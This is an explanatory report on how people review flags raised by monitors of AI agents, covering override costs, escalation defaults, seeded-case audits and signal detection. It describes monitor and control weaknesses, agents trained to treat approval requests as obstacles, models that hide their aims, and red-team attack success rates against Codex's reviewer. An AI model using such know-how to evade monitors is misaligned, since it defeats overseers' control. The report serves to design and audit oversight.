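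Filings by the largest banks could also outweigh any change elsewhere. These banks file more than 500 reports a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week. Butler expects AI agents that screen cases and write reports to raise the numbers considerably over the next two to four years. That increase, driven by the cheaper reporting Takáts warned about, could hide any reduction from the guidance. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, told Butler that nobody had ever got into trouble for filing too much and he doubted anyone would.

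A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 comes closer to Takáts's remedy because it would change the penalties. For banks that have set up an effective programme, regulators would generally reserve major enforcement for a "significant or systemic failure" in running it, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. A bank would then have less reason to file a report just to avoid being fined for a single missed transaction.

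### Who can object to a needless flag?

In both fields, when a company upholds a false alarm, much of the burden falls on others. A user loses a lawful post, or an investigator spends an afternoon on an innocent customer. If the company can also be fined for misses but not for false alarms, it has two reasons to uphold doubtful flags. Similarly, an AI company's incident team spends time on the false alarms that reviewers uphold.

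Meta restores some posts after users appeal, and each successful appeal reveals a wrong removal that the company might not have found itself. A bank's customer usually can't contest a suspicious activity report, because the bank must not reveal that it has filed one. Regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may discuss possible fraud with these customers as long as they keep the report secret, as Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* describes.

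A needlessly upheld flag on an AI agent could resemble either case. If the incident team stops an agent during urgent work, the agent's owner will probably notice and object. If the team only reads the agent's logs, or pauses a background job that nobody is waiting for, nobody may object. The team knows it has wasted its time, and it can tell the reviewer more easily than FinCEN can tell a bank which of its reports were useless. Unless it does, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that reviewers are upholding the right flags.

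## What should happen to a flag by default, and which decision should need more work?

Reviewers sometimes run out of time, can't tell whether a flag is right, or never open it. An organisation needs a rule for what happens to the flag in these cases, called an escalation default. If the queue is long, this rule may determine the outcome of more flags than the reviewers do.

### When nobody decides

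The main options are to block the action, let it go ahead, pause it for a fixed time, or pass the flag to a second person. Blocking or pausing an action works only if the monitor checks it before it runs, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If the monitor reads logs afterwards, as at the invented company, the closest option is to stop or pause the agent's remaining work.

The earlier figures give a rough way to choose between blocking a flagged action and letting it run. Suppose a miss is as bad as 19 wasted two-hour investigations and 2% of flags are real. Blocking is then better only if stopping a harmless action makes its owner lose less than about 45 minutes of work. If the company could undo nine-tenths of the harm, the limit would fall to under five minutes. If the harm were permanent and 20% of flags were real, it would rise to more than nine hours.

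| Default | Harm | Cost of delay | Base rate | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Hard to undo | Low | High | Few |
| Let it proceed | Easy to undo | High | Low | Someone to undo the harm |
| Pause | Hard to undo | Low for a short wait | Middling | Reviewers who answer in time |
| Second person | Hard to undo | Low | Middling | Better-informed staff with time to spare |

A pause also needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI agents, the organisation chooses whether to cancel or hold an action that nobody approves in time. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent stays suspended until a higher authority answers, so it could be stopped for a whole weekend.

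*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves a flagged action with its context and lets the agent work on other tasks while the action awaits review. If someone approves the action, the agent resumes from the same point. Delays then disrupt the agent's work much less, which makes a cautious default more practical. However, a database may change before someone approves a command to alter it, so the system should recheck old approvals.

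Claude Code blocks an action if the server that should review it times out or returns no readable verdict, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a guide to the product's settings. If the classifier repeatedly blocks an agent that is running with nobody to ask, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action, whereas an earlier design ended the process.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send actions to a second AI model for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex treats a timeout differently from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. A company could similarly log unopened flags as unreviewed, rather than as upheld or dismissed.

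The choice of default can also depend on the action. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should ask a person whenever its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. The guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so an agent that answers customers by email would ask about every message.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes avoiding this by sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the safest, and a person reviews only the rest. Categories that are too coarse lead the rules to block safe actions, while categories that are too fine are a burden to keep up to date. These are all engineering proposals, and none includes a trial of how reviewers behave under it.

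### A thousand upheld flags and room for 200

Whether passing doubtful flags on is the safest default depends on how many the next team can investigate. Suppose the 12-minute dismissal form leads reviewers at the invented company to uphold 1,000 of the month's 2,000 flags, including all 40 real ones. The incident team can investigate 200 a month, so its backlog grows by 800 a month.

If the team takes cases in order, the 200 cases it investigates each month will include about eight real ones. A case that arrives at the end of the first month will wait four months, and one that arrives at the end of the first year will wait four years. If less cautious reviewers upheld only 200 flags and wrongly dismissed ten real cases, the team would investigate the other 30 within about a month. The company would therefore be safer than with reviewers who missed nothing, even though a quarter of the real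 cases were dismissed.

The team might still reach a case in the backlog and withdraw the agent's access. But the backlog never shrinks, and customer records that left the network a year ago are hard to recover.

The incident team could instead start with the most suspicious cases. This would work well if reviewers recorded how likely they thought each case was to be real. But reviewers who upheld flags unread to avoid the form would have no estimate to record, so the team would have to read those cases itself and would have less time for investigations.

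Reviewers who uphold 960 false alarms save themselves 192 hours of forms but create 1,920 hours of investigation. That is enough work for about 12 full-time staff, so hiring more investigators would be expensive. Passing unopened flags on by default can also overload investigators, even if overriding a flag requires no form. If reviewers left 300 flags unopened each month, those flags alone would exceed the team's capacity, although only about six would be real.

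Too much caution can also drive people to avoid the checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that some OpenAI staff responded to frequent approval requests from Codex by switching to a mode with no enforced limits, and a sizable minority responded by allowing every command that began with "python". Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off all prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands.

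### How good are people's overrides?

Making flags harder to dismiss might still be worthwhile if people usually make things worse when they overrule a machine. The best evidence that they do comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

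To evaluate these overrides, the researchers had to know what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so all judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases showed how often such defendants got into trouble. The researchers used this to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Matching the release rates kept a judge from looking less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm.

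By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. If overriding had taken more work, they might have done it less often, and the average decision would probably have improved. McLaughlin and Spiess's conclusion that such penalties never help assumes that people use what they know well, and most of these judges did not.

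But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seem to have used relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. Making every override take more work would have discouraged these judges too.

Limiting how often judges could override the algorithm would not have singled out the weak ones, because the better judges overrode it about as often as the rest. Years of experience did not predict skill either. The city could in principle have restricted only judges with poor records, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with about 600 cases per judge, estimates of each judge's skill were too imprecise to identify the weak ones reliably.

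The city did require pretrial officers, who prepare the reports for judges, to get a supervisor's approval before recommending an override. They recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always to something harsher. Perhaps officers seldom proposed leniency, or supervisors seldom approved it. Either way, a company that requires a second signature should check whether it mostly stops wrong decisions or just those that someone could be blamed for.

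For a monitoring team, the most useful part of this study is that it held the release rate fixed. The invented company could run an equivalent test by comparing the 200 flags that reviewers uphold with the 200 that the monitor scores as most suspicious. If the monitor's 200 contained more real cases, the company should use the monitor's scores to choose which flags go to the incident team. It would still have no reason to uphold 1,000 flags. Evidence that machines rank cases better than people supports using their rankings, but it supports making dismissal take more work only if reviewers uphold too few flags.

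### Reasons for both answers

Several other designs might improve reviewers' decisions without making every dismissal take more work. AI companies have published tests of only one, which gives the decision to someone who isn't affected by delays, and the reviewer in those tests was a model. Some of the other designs appear in products for AI agents, but how they affect people who review a monitor's flags can only be inferred from other fields.

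The simplest option is to ask reviewers for one short reason whichever way they decide, which leaves the decision threshold unchanged. At a minute per flag, this would take the hypothetical company's reviewers about 33 hours a month, compared with 392 hours for the dismissal forms. The Dutch security analysts who had to record the same steps for both decisions missed fewer attacks, although they also had a better procedure to follow.

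A reason for upholding a flag is easier to copy from the flag than a reason for overriding it, so the company could ask reviewers for the same fact in either case, such as who owns the storage address. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends listing the claims a reviewer must establish before accepting an agent's work, with the evidence for each, and recording how often people approve without opening that evidence.

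### More effort for graver flags

A company could also make flags harder to override as the possible harm increases. The code editor Cursor lets administrators choose whether an agent's action is allowed, triggers a warning, needs an extra step or is refused, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products. Other agents let them only allow or refuse an action.

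To clear a block in Claude Code's auto mode, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, before the agent can force-push, which means overwriting a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch, or version of the project, that it will overwrite. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough. The approval normally covers one action, and users cannot clear some blocks without leaving auto mode.

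To override a refusal, Codex users choose the refused action from a list of up to ten. Their approval covers only that exact action for one retry. The reviewing model checks the action again and may still refuse it. These steps take seconds, but they direct the user's attention to the specific action, which a long general form does not. Neither company has published how often such overrides are right.

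Hospital evidence on grading alerts by severity is discouraging. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of drug alerts. Doctors did not seem to accept advice more often when alerts were graded by risk, or when the software required a reason for rejecting them. The review left out hard stops, which have changed doctors' behaviour in trials.

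A careful reviewer already upholds grave flags more readily because a miss would do more harm, even if those flags are no more likely to be real. If a miss were as bad as 99 wasted investigations, the reviewer should uphold any flag with more than a 1% chance of being real. A dismissal form that took half as much work as an investigation would lower that threshold to 0.5%. Among flags right at the threshold, reviewers would then send on about twice as many false alarms for each real case. If a grave flag deserves more work, the company should require more checking before either decision, not just more paperwork for dismissals.

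### Letting reviewers be unsure

A reviewer who has to uphold or dismiss every flag may guess, or choose whichever answer is safer for them. A third button marked "unsure" would send the case to a second reviewer.

A second look is most valuable for flags near the threshold. If a flag has a 4% chance of being real, a conclusive check is worth up to about an hour and a half, or 0.76 of the time an investigation takes. If the chance is 0.1%, the check is worth little more than two minutes. The company therefore wants reviewers to use the button for a few doubtful cases.

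If the button for requesting a second look took no work to use while dismissing a flag still required a 12-minute form, reviewers would use the button to get rid of obvious false alarms. If they sent on half of the 2,000 monthly flags and a colleague spent ten minutes on each, the second looks would take 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The company could prevent much of this by removing the form and asking unsure reviewers to name the fact they are missing. Reviewers would need to write only a few words, and the colleague would know where to start.

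An "unsure" button would let human reviewers of AI flags refer a decision to someone else, much as security analysts already ask a colleague for advice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports agents that refer a decision to a person when their own confidence is low. That feature addresses the agent's uncertainty rather than the reviewer's. Whether reviewers would use an "unsure" button sparingly is untested.

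### A first opinion before the monitor's

Reviewers could record a first judgement before they see the monitor's explanation. They would then have to look at the case themselves, and the explanation could not shape their first impression. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this for people who check an agent's work. In the radiology experiment, a first reading without AI also reduced how much people blamed the doctor for a miss.

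The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research on designs that interrupt people before they can accept an AI's advice, for example by making them commit to an answer first. In one-off decisions, these designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such designs failed to reduce the AI's influence. They were least effective for participants who were less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking.

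A first judgement can also do harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. A reviewer who has already written "harmless" may look for faults in the monitor's explanation.

Reviewers on a monitoring team also know that the monitor flagged every case in their queue. The company can hide the monitor's score and reasons, but it can't hide the verdict unless it mixes in many unflagged cases. Adding 2,000 of those each month would give reviewers even odds of guessing whether a case was flagged, but it would also double the reading.

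It may be better to make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A monitor's explanation might help if it linked directly to the line in the log and the record of who owns the storage address. None of the experiments tested people who review flags on AI agents.

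### Protecting careful dismissals

If reviewers fear blame, the company could promise not to punish them for a wrong dismissal if they had documented a sensible check. Bail judges in Kentucky became more lenient when state law recommended release, which Albright attributes to protection from blame. Putting more pressure on reviewers seems a poor alternative, since Angelova and colleagues found that judges' extra caution before elections barely changed defendants' misconduct.

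The record that protects a reviewer from blame is itself a form to fill in, so it has to be short. In the earlier example, expected blame lowered a reviewer's threshold from 5% to 2.5%. If a 12-minute record removed all the blame, the threshold would rise to 4.5%. An hour-long record would leave it at 2.5%, and a longer one would lower it further.

Reviewers don't need to write a record of their reasons for every dismissal. If the record were optional, a reviewer facing that much blame would find it worth the 12 minutes only for flags with more than a 0.5% chance of being real. Reviewers could close the obvious false alarms with a click, and the company would get written reasons for the doubtful flags.

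Fear of blame also gives reviewers a reason to check flags, and a promise of protection removes it. The promise should therefore cover only dismissals where the record shows what the reviewer looked up. Managers also have to keep the promise after a real incident, because if they punish the first protected reviewer whose dismissal leads to a leak, the others will go back to upholding doubtful flags. No AI company has published a test of such a promise.

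### Asking whoever knows

In the review by Hussain and colleagues, matching alerts to people's roles was the only change that appeared to make doctors accept more advice. This usually meant sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor if necessary.

The main comparison used 22 studies that checked patients' charts for later corrections rather than only counting clicks. In the 15 studies that interrupted doctors with a pop-up, doctors accepted 38.67% of the advice on average. In the seven that used another method, they accepted 61.57%. Only four of those seven sent alerts to pharmacists. Two delivered them by fax or post, and one required the doctor to start the check.

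How researchers count acceptance matters almost as much. Three studies measured it both by clicks on the alert and from patients' charts, and in one of them the rate was 18% by clicks and 47% from the charts. The two can differ because a doctor may close an alert and correct the dose later. Similarly, a company that counted only button presses would miss a reviewer who dismissed a flag and then asked the agent's owner to change its access.

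The review does not prove that routing alerts to pharmacists improves decisions. The studies covered different hospitals and different kinds of alert, and they measured whether doctors accepted the advice, not whether it was right. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists may have put the advice more politely, left out some of the detail, and filtered out irrelevant alerts. If filtering explains the result, doctors accepted a larger share of the alerts because a larger share were relevant.

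The owner who gave an AI agent its task is often the person who knows most. The owner can say at once whether the storage address belongs to a contractor, but also wants the work finished, as Claude Code's users do. The company could therefore ask the owner about the address and leave the decision to the reviewer.

Existing products already use this kind of information. In OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the reviewing model may approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems, which administrators can supply by listing trusted destinations. The reviewer then has that context in advance, so nobody has to ask for it each time. Neither example shows whether human reviewers decide better with the owner's help.

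### Keeping delay out of the decision

Claude Code users delay their own work whenever they refuse a prompt, and Trębacz and colleagues see a similar conflict in the agent. Developers train it to complete the user's task, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. Codex therefore uses a separate model whose only job is to decide whether the action should run.

In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without permission. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have been asked about all 720.

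On artificial test cases, the reviewing model refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far, and 99.3% of three kinds of attack that used planted instructions. On real traffic, it approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer offers little protection against a model that hides its aims, since that model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

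Attackers had more success in an outside test by the firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded under Auto-review, compared with 19.03% under full access. This comparison doesn't show how much the separate reviewer helped by itself, because full access also removes the sandbox. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

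The reviewer in all these tests is a model. A human reviewer who isn't affected by the delay may err the other way and hold up harmless work. The company could show reviewers how long each paused agent has been waiting and what its owner needs it for. They could then take the delay into account without suffering it themselves, but they might also try to keep waiting times down and approve too quickly.

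## How can an organisation tell whether override costs are distorting its reviews?

The dismissal rate alone can't show whether the dismissal form is distorting decisions at the invented company, though a manager who suspects the form will probably check that rate first. A low rate can come from a good monitor or careless reading as well as from a burdensome form.

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed it in 95% of cases. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor, notes that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judge for themselves.

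*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. The comparison catches the worst cases, since no careful reviewer would dismiss only 5% of flags when 98% are false. But a matching rate is weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who dismissed 98% of flags at random would also match the error rate and would, on average, dismiss 39 of the 40 real cases.

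Five other methods give better evidence. The easiest measures only the burden each decision places on the reviewer, and the most demanding can establish that this burden changes decisions.

### What each choice costs

In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) uses "sludge" to mean excessive or unjustified friction, such as pointless paperwork, and proposes that companies and governments regularly check their own procedures for it. The OECD's *Spotting the sludge* describes a method developed by the government of New South Wales. Auditors list every action a person must take, estimate the time for each, score how hard it is, and note psychological costs such as embarrassment or anxiety. Most audits cover public services, but some teams have examined internal work such as recruitment.

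A sludge audit normally follows one route through a procedure. To find a cost asymmetry, the company has to compare the route for dismissing a flag with the route for upholding it. The results at the invented company might look like this.

| Step | Minutes to dismiss | Minutes to uphold |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who owns the storage address | 6 | 0 |
| Fill in the form, or click | 12 | 0 |
| Get a colleague's signature | 4 | 0 |
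| Answer later questions, on average | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total | 23.5 | 1 |

The time spent on later questions is an average because most decisions lead to none. Here, one dismissal in 20 leads to a 30-minute conversation, and one upheld flag in ten leads to a 10-minute one.

Some of the difference is useful. Sunstein does not count helpful friction, such as a prompt asking whether someone really wants to delete a file, as sludge. Finding the owner takes six minutes and is the check the company wants reviewers to make, so it should try to shorten the other 16 minutes, which go to the form and signature.

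The audit measures the size of the costs but not how much they matter to reviewers, which depends on how reviewers weigh their own time against the company's losses. Blame is harder to measure than time because it depends on what reviewers expect. The company could ask reviewers anonymously what they think would happen after each kind of mistake, and compare their answers with what happened after the last few mistakes of that kind.

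### Reading decided flags again

An organisation can check whether decisions were right by having a second reader judge a random sample of both dismissed and upheld flags. The European Union report distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first verdict, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. An audit needs the parallel kind, because a reader who sees the first verdict may go along with it. The second reader also should not have to fill in the dismissal form.

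Suppose reviewers dismissed 1,800 of a month's 2,000 flags, and the second reader finds no misses in a random 100 of those dismissals. If 3% of all the dismissals were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no misses about one time in 20, so the company can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3%. A 3% miss rate would mean 54 misses, which is more than the month's 40 real cases. The sample therefore does not rule out that reviewers dismissed every real case.

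If a sample of n flags contains no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. By the same rule, up to one in ten of the chats outside Anthropic's random sample of 30 could have been bad. To rule out ten or more misses among the 1,800 dismissals, the second reader would have to check about 470 flags and find none. To rule out four or more, the reader would have to check about 950 and find none, which would take 158 hours at ten minutes per flag.

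Spreading the work over a longer period takes less effort. If the second reader checks 100 dismissals a month for a year and finds no misses, the upper limit is again about 54 misses, but that is now 11% of the year's 480 real cases. This assumes that the form, the monitor and the reviewers stayed much the same all year.

The company can also focus the sample on dismissals where misses are most likely. The European Union report recommends sampling more heavily when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. If the second reader took all 100 flags from the 300 dismissals with the highest monitor scores and found no misses, the company could rule out eight or more misses in that group. It would learn nothing about the other 1,500 dismissals, so some of the sample should still come from them.

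These limits assume that the second reader never overlooks a real case. If the reader notices only 80%, the upper limit for a clean sample of 100 rises from 54 misses to about 66. Expert re-reading seems to identify decisions that matter, at least in hospitals. Poly and colleagues found that dismissals judged inappropriate were associated with a higher risk of harm from drugs than those judged appropriate.

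To check whether reviewers upheld flags against their own judgment, an organisation can give the upheld flags to a second reader who has the same information but no form to fill in. The incident team's findings are not enough for this check, because they show which flags were false alarms but not whether the reviewers believed the flags. If the second reader would have dismissed 60 of 100 upheld flags, something probably pushed the first reviewers towards upholding, though the second reader may just be less cautious. Reviewers could take turns as second readers of each other's cases, so that differences in personal caution would largely cancel out.

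The recorded verdict may also differ from what the reviewer did next. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a hospital study that sampled both dismissed and accepted alerts, found that many physicians who seemed to follow an alert later prescribed the same thing again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as a dismissal. An auditor at the invented company should check whether a reviewer who upheld a flag then told the incident team to ignore it.

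### Planting cases with known answers

Re-reading is slow because real cases are rare. The company can instead plant test cases, choosing how many to use and knowing the right answers in advance. Pistillo and colleagues point to two American precedents. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons projected onto live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

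They propose that AI companies run a similar test by planting flaws in their agents' work, such as a backdoor in a code change, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who review an AI monitor's flags. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

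To study override costs, a company should put seeded cases directly into the review queue as if the monitor had flagged them. If the cases pass through the monitor first, the count of missed cases combines the monitor's failures with the reviewers'. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests using synthetic failures, outputs already known to be bad, or replays of near misses.

If reviewers uphold 48 of 60 harmful seeded cases, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%. If they detect real cases at a similar rate, they probably miss between 5 and 13 of the month's 40 real harmful cases. The organisation therefore learns much more about misses from the 60 seeded cases than from re-reading 100 dismissals.

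However, harmful seeded cases can't show that a dismissal form is too long, because reviewers who upheld every flag to avoid the form would catch all 60. The company also has to plant harmless cases and count how often reviewers uphold them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues of a problem and the perceived costs of errors affect how they interpret them. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to give one answer. The usual measure of ability is

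d′ = z(share of harmful cases upheld) − z(share of harmless cases upheld)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Three invented sets of results show what the measure adds.

| Reviewers | Harmful cases upheld | Harmless cases upheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Long form, still reading | 95% | 32% | 2.1 |
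| Long form, no longer reading | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Reviewers who face the long override form but still read the cases can tell harmful from harmless as well as before, and are just more willing to uphold flags. Those who have stopped reading catch just as many harmful cases but can no longer tell them from harmless ones. A shorter form should help the first group immediately, while the second may also need to get back into the habit of reading. The formula for d′, the measure of how well reviewers tell the cases apart, assumes that the evidence for harmful and harmless cases follows bell curves of equal width, so small differences in d′ mean little.

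Seeded cases can also be easier than real ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people notice when face recognition software has wrongly matched two photographs. At the strictest setting tested, people caught wrong matches less than half as often as at looser settings, presumably because the remaining wrong matches were between people who looked very alike. As a monitor improves, its remaining mistakes may also become harder to spot, and seeded cases designed for the old version would then overstate how well reviewers catch them.

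Planting cases also changes the queue. Adding 60 harmful cases to the month's 2,000 flags raises the harmful share from 2% to about 5%, which gives reviewers more reason to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI model checking drafts for wrong figures checked more as the error rate rose, when researchers told it the true rate. If people respond the same way, the extra care is welcome, but the 80% detection rate would apply only while the company kept planting cases.

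The same experiment suggests testing reviewers under normal working conditions. The model caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups, and all of them with nine. The detection rate reviewers achieve with unlimited time may be a poor guide to their rate when they are busy.

The company also needs to remove upheld seeded cases before they reach the incident team. Otherwise the 48 that reviewers caught would take up about a quarter of the team's monthly capacity.

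### Changing the paperwork at random

To establish that the form caused the mistakes, which even a good seeded test cannot do, the company has to vary only the form. For a month, its software could randomly assign each flag either the 12-minute form or a one-sentence reason, and tell the reviewer which applies when they open the case. Random assignment would make the two groups of flags similar, so a clear difference in the share of flags upheld would be due to the form.

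With about 1,000 flags in each group, the company would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of flags upheld from 10% to 14%. A month's flags are therefore enough to detect a fairly modest effect on decisions, but not an effect on misses, because each group would contain only about 20 real cases. If reviewers caught 19 with one form and 16 with the other, chance could easily explain the gap. Adding 60 harmful seeded cases to each group would help, since catching 57 of them with one form and 48 with the other is unlikely to be luck.

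If the company assigns forms flag by flag, reviewers might leave the long-form flags until last, or resent the long form more after using the short one. The company could assign each reviewer one form instead, but with only six reviewers, one unusually cautious person could distort the result. Assigning forms by week avoids both problems, although the trial would have to run for several months.

The company should also decide in advance what results would make it stop the test. Continuing in order to collect more data could do harm if the short form led reviewers to dismiss clearly harmful seeded cases, or if the long form left urgent cases waiting behind false alarms. The hospital trial in Pennsylvania ended early because of similar delays.

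### Estimating the threshold reviewers use

A company that can't run a trial may still be able to estimate its reviewers' threshold from past decisions. Suppose the monitor gives each flag a probability of harm, and reviewers uphold 38% of flags scored at 2% and 62% of those scored at 3%. This suggests they would uphold about half of flags scored at 2.5%, which is their implied threshold. The company wants a threshold of 5%, twice as high.

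The estimate can show that reviewers and the company disagree, but not why. Under the threshold formula, either a dismissal form or fear of blame could explain the difference. Reviewers could also face no personal costs but believe that a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 19 times.

It also relies on two strong assumptions. The monitor's scores must be accurate, so that about 2% of flags scored at 2% are real. Reviewers must also know nothing important beyond the score, which is unlikely if they read the cases. The estimate becomes more misleading as reviewers get better. A perfect reviewer would uphold only the real flags, which are 2% of those scored at 2% and half of those scored at 50%, so the method would put this reviewer's threshold at 50%, whatever it really was.

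Reviewers could write down their estimate of the chance of harm before deciding. The organisation could then see the estimate at which they switch from dismissing flags to upholding them, and use seeded cases to test whether the estimates are accurate. But a reviewer who expects a manager to read the estimates may adjust them to fit the decision.

An organisation can also look for distortion by comparing reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 flags at random. The first upholds 100, of which the incident team finds 18 to be real, and the second upholds 200, of which 20 are real. The second reviewer upheld 100 more flags, but these added only two real cases, a rate of 2%. That is well below 5%, so the second reviewer seems to be upholding flags that the company would rather dismiss.

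The company can do this calculation without knowing anything about the dismissed flags, but it assumes that the two reviewers are equally skilled and that the cautious one would have upheld every flag the other upheld. Because only two of the extra flags were real cases, the company would need many months of data before drawing conclusions about a particular person.

### When reviewers' verdicts train the monitor

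Many organisations want to use reviewers' decisions to improve the monitor. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) explain how this could work in hospitals in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*. If clinicians keep choosing "benefits outweigh risks" when they reject an alert about high-dose opioids after surgery, the hospital may change when the alert appears. An earlier project sorted the reasons for rejecting advice into six broad groups and 28 narrower ones to make such patterns easier to find.

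An override cost can corrupt this feedback. If reviewers at the invented company uphold 1,000 flags a month to avoid the form, only 40 of those flags are real. A team that treated every upheld flag as an example of harm would train the next monitor on 960 wrong labels. It would also conclude that the current monitor is right half the time, when the true figure is 2%.

The new monitor would learn to give similar harmless actions higher scores. Reviewers would then see more of these flags, with more confident warnings, and have even less reason to fill in a form to dismiss them. The system would never record the explanations that would have exposed the mistake, such as "the contractor has a right to these records", because reviewers write them only when they dismiss a flag.

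If upholding a flag is harder for reviewers than dismissing it, the damage is harder to notice. Reviewers dismiss real cases, which are then used as examples of harmless behaviour for the next monitor, so it stops flagging cases like them. Re-reading dismissed flags or planting cases among them would not find these new cases, because they never enter the review queue.

The incident team's findings make better labels than the reviewers' verdicts, but they cover only upheld flags that the team had time to investigate. The company should label the other upheld flags as unknown rather than harmful. For dismissed flags, it can use the random sample from its audit. If the second reader checks 100 of 1,800 dismissals, each checked dismissal represents 18 and should have a weight of 18 in training. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends leaving a share of decisions entirely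 to people, partly to maintain their skills and partly to supply training data. Labels from those decisions would at least be free of the monitor's influence.

### How audits fail

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded cases if the cases use invented project names, involve agents with no history, or arrive every Monday. They would then do well on the test and badly on everything else. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently if they merely suspect a test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly. The company could also ask a few departing reviewers to pick out the seeded cases from a mixed set. If they do much better than chance, the company needs new seeded cases.

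Feedback makes this problem worse. At airports, according to the European Union report, the software immediately shows screeners whether they spotted or missed a fictitious weapon. This keeps them alert and gives them practice, but it also lets them learn what a planted image looks like. A company could give feedback on one set of seeded cases to train reviewers and keep another set for measurement.

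Targets can also make a useful measure unreliable. If managers reward reviewers for catching harmful seeded cases, reviewers can earn the full reward by upholding every flag. If managers set a target of dismissing 90% of flags, reviewers can meet it without reading any. Neither shortcut works if managers reward only correct decisions on both harmful and harmless seeded cases, as long as reviewers can't tell which cases are seeded.

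Auditors have incentives too. An auditor may share the blame for approving a dismissal if the case turns out to be real, but risks nothing by saying that the reviewer should have upheld the flag. An auditor in this position will find too many misses, for the same reason that reviewers uphold too many flags. An auditor who reports to the head of the monitoring team may be tempted to find too few misses.

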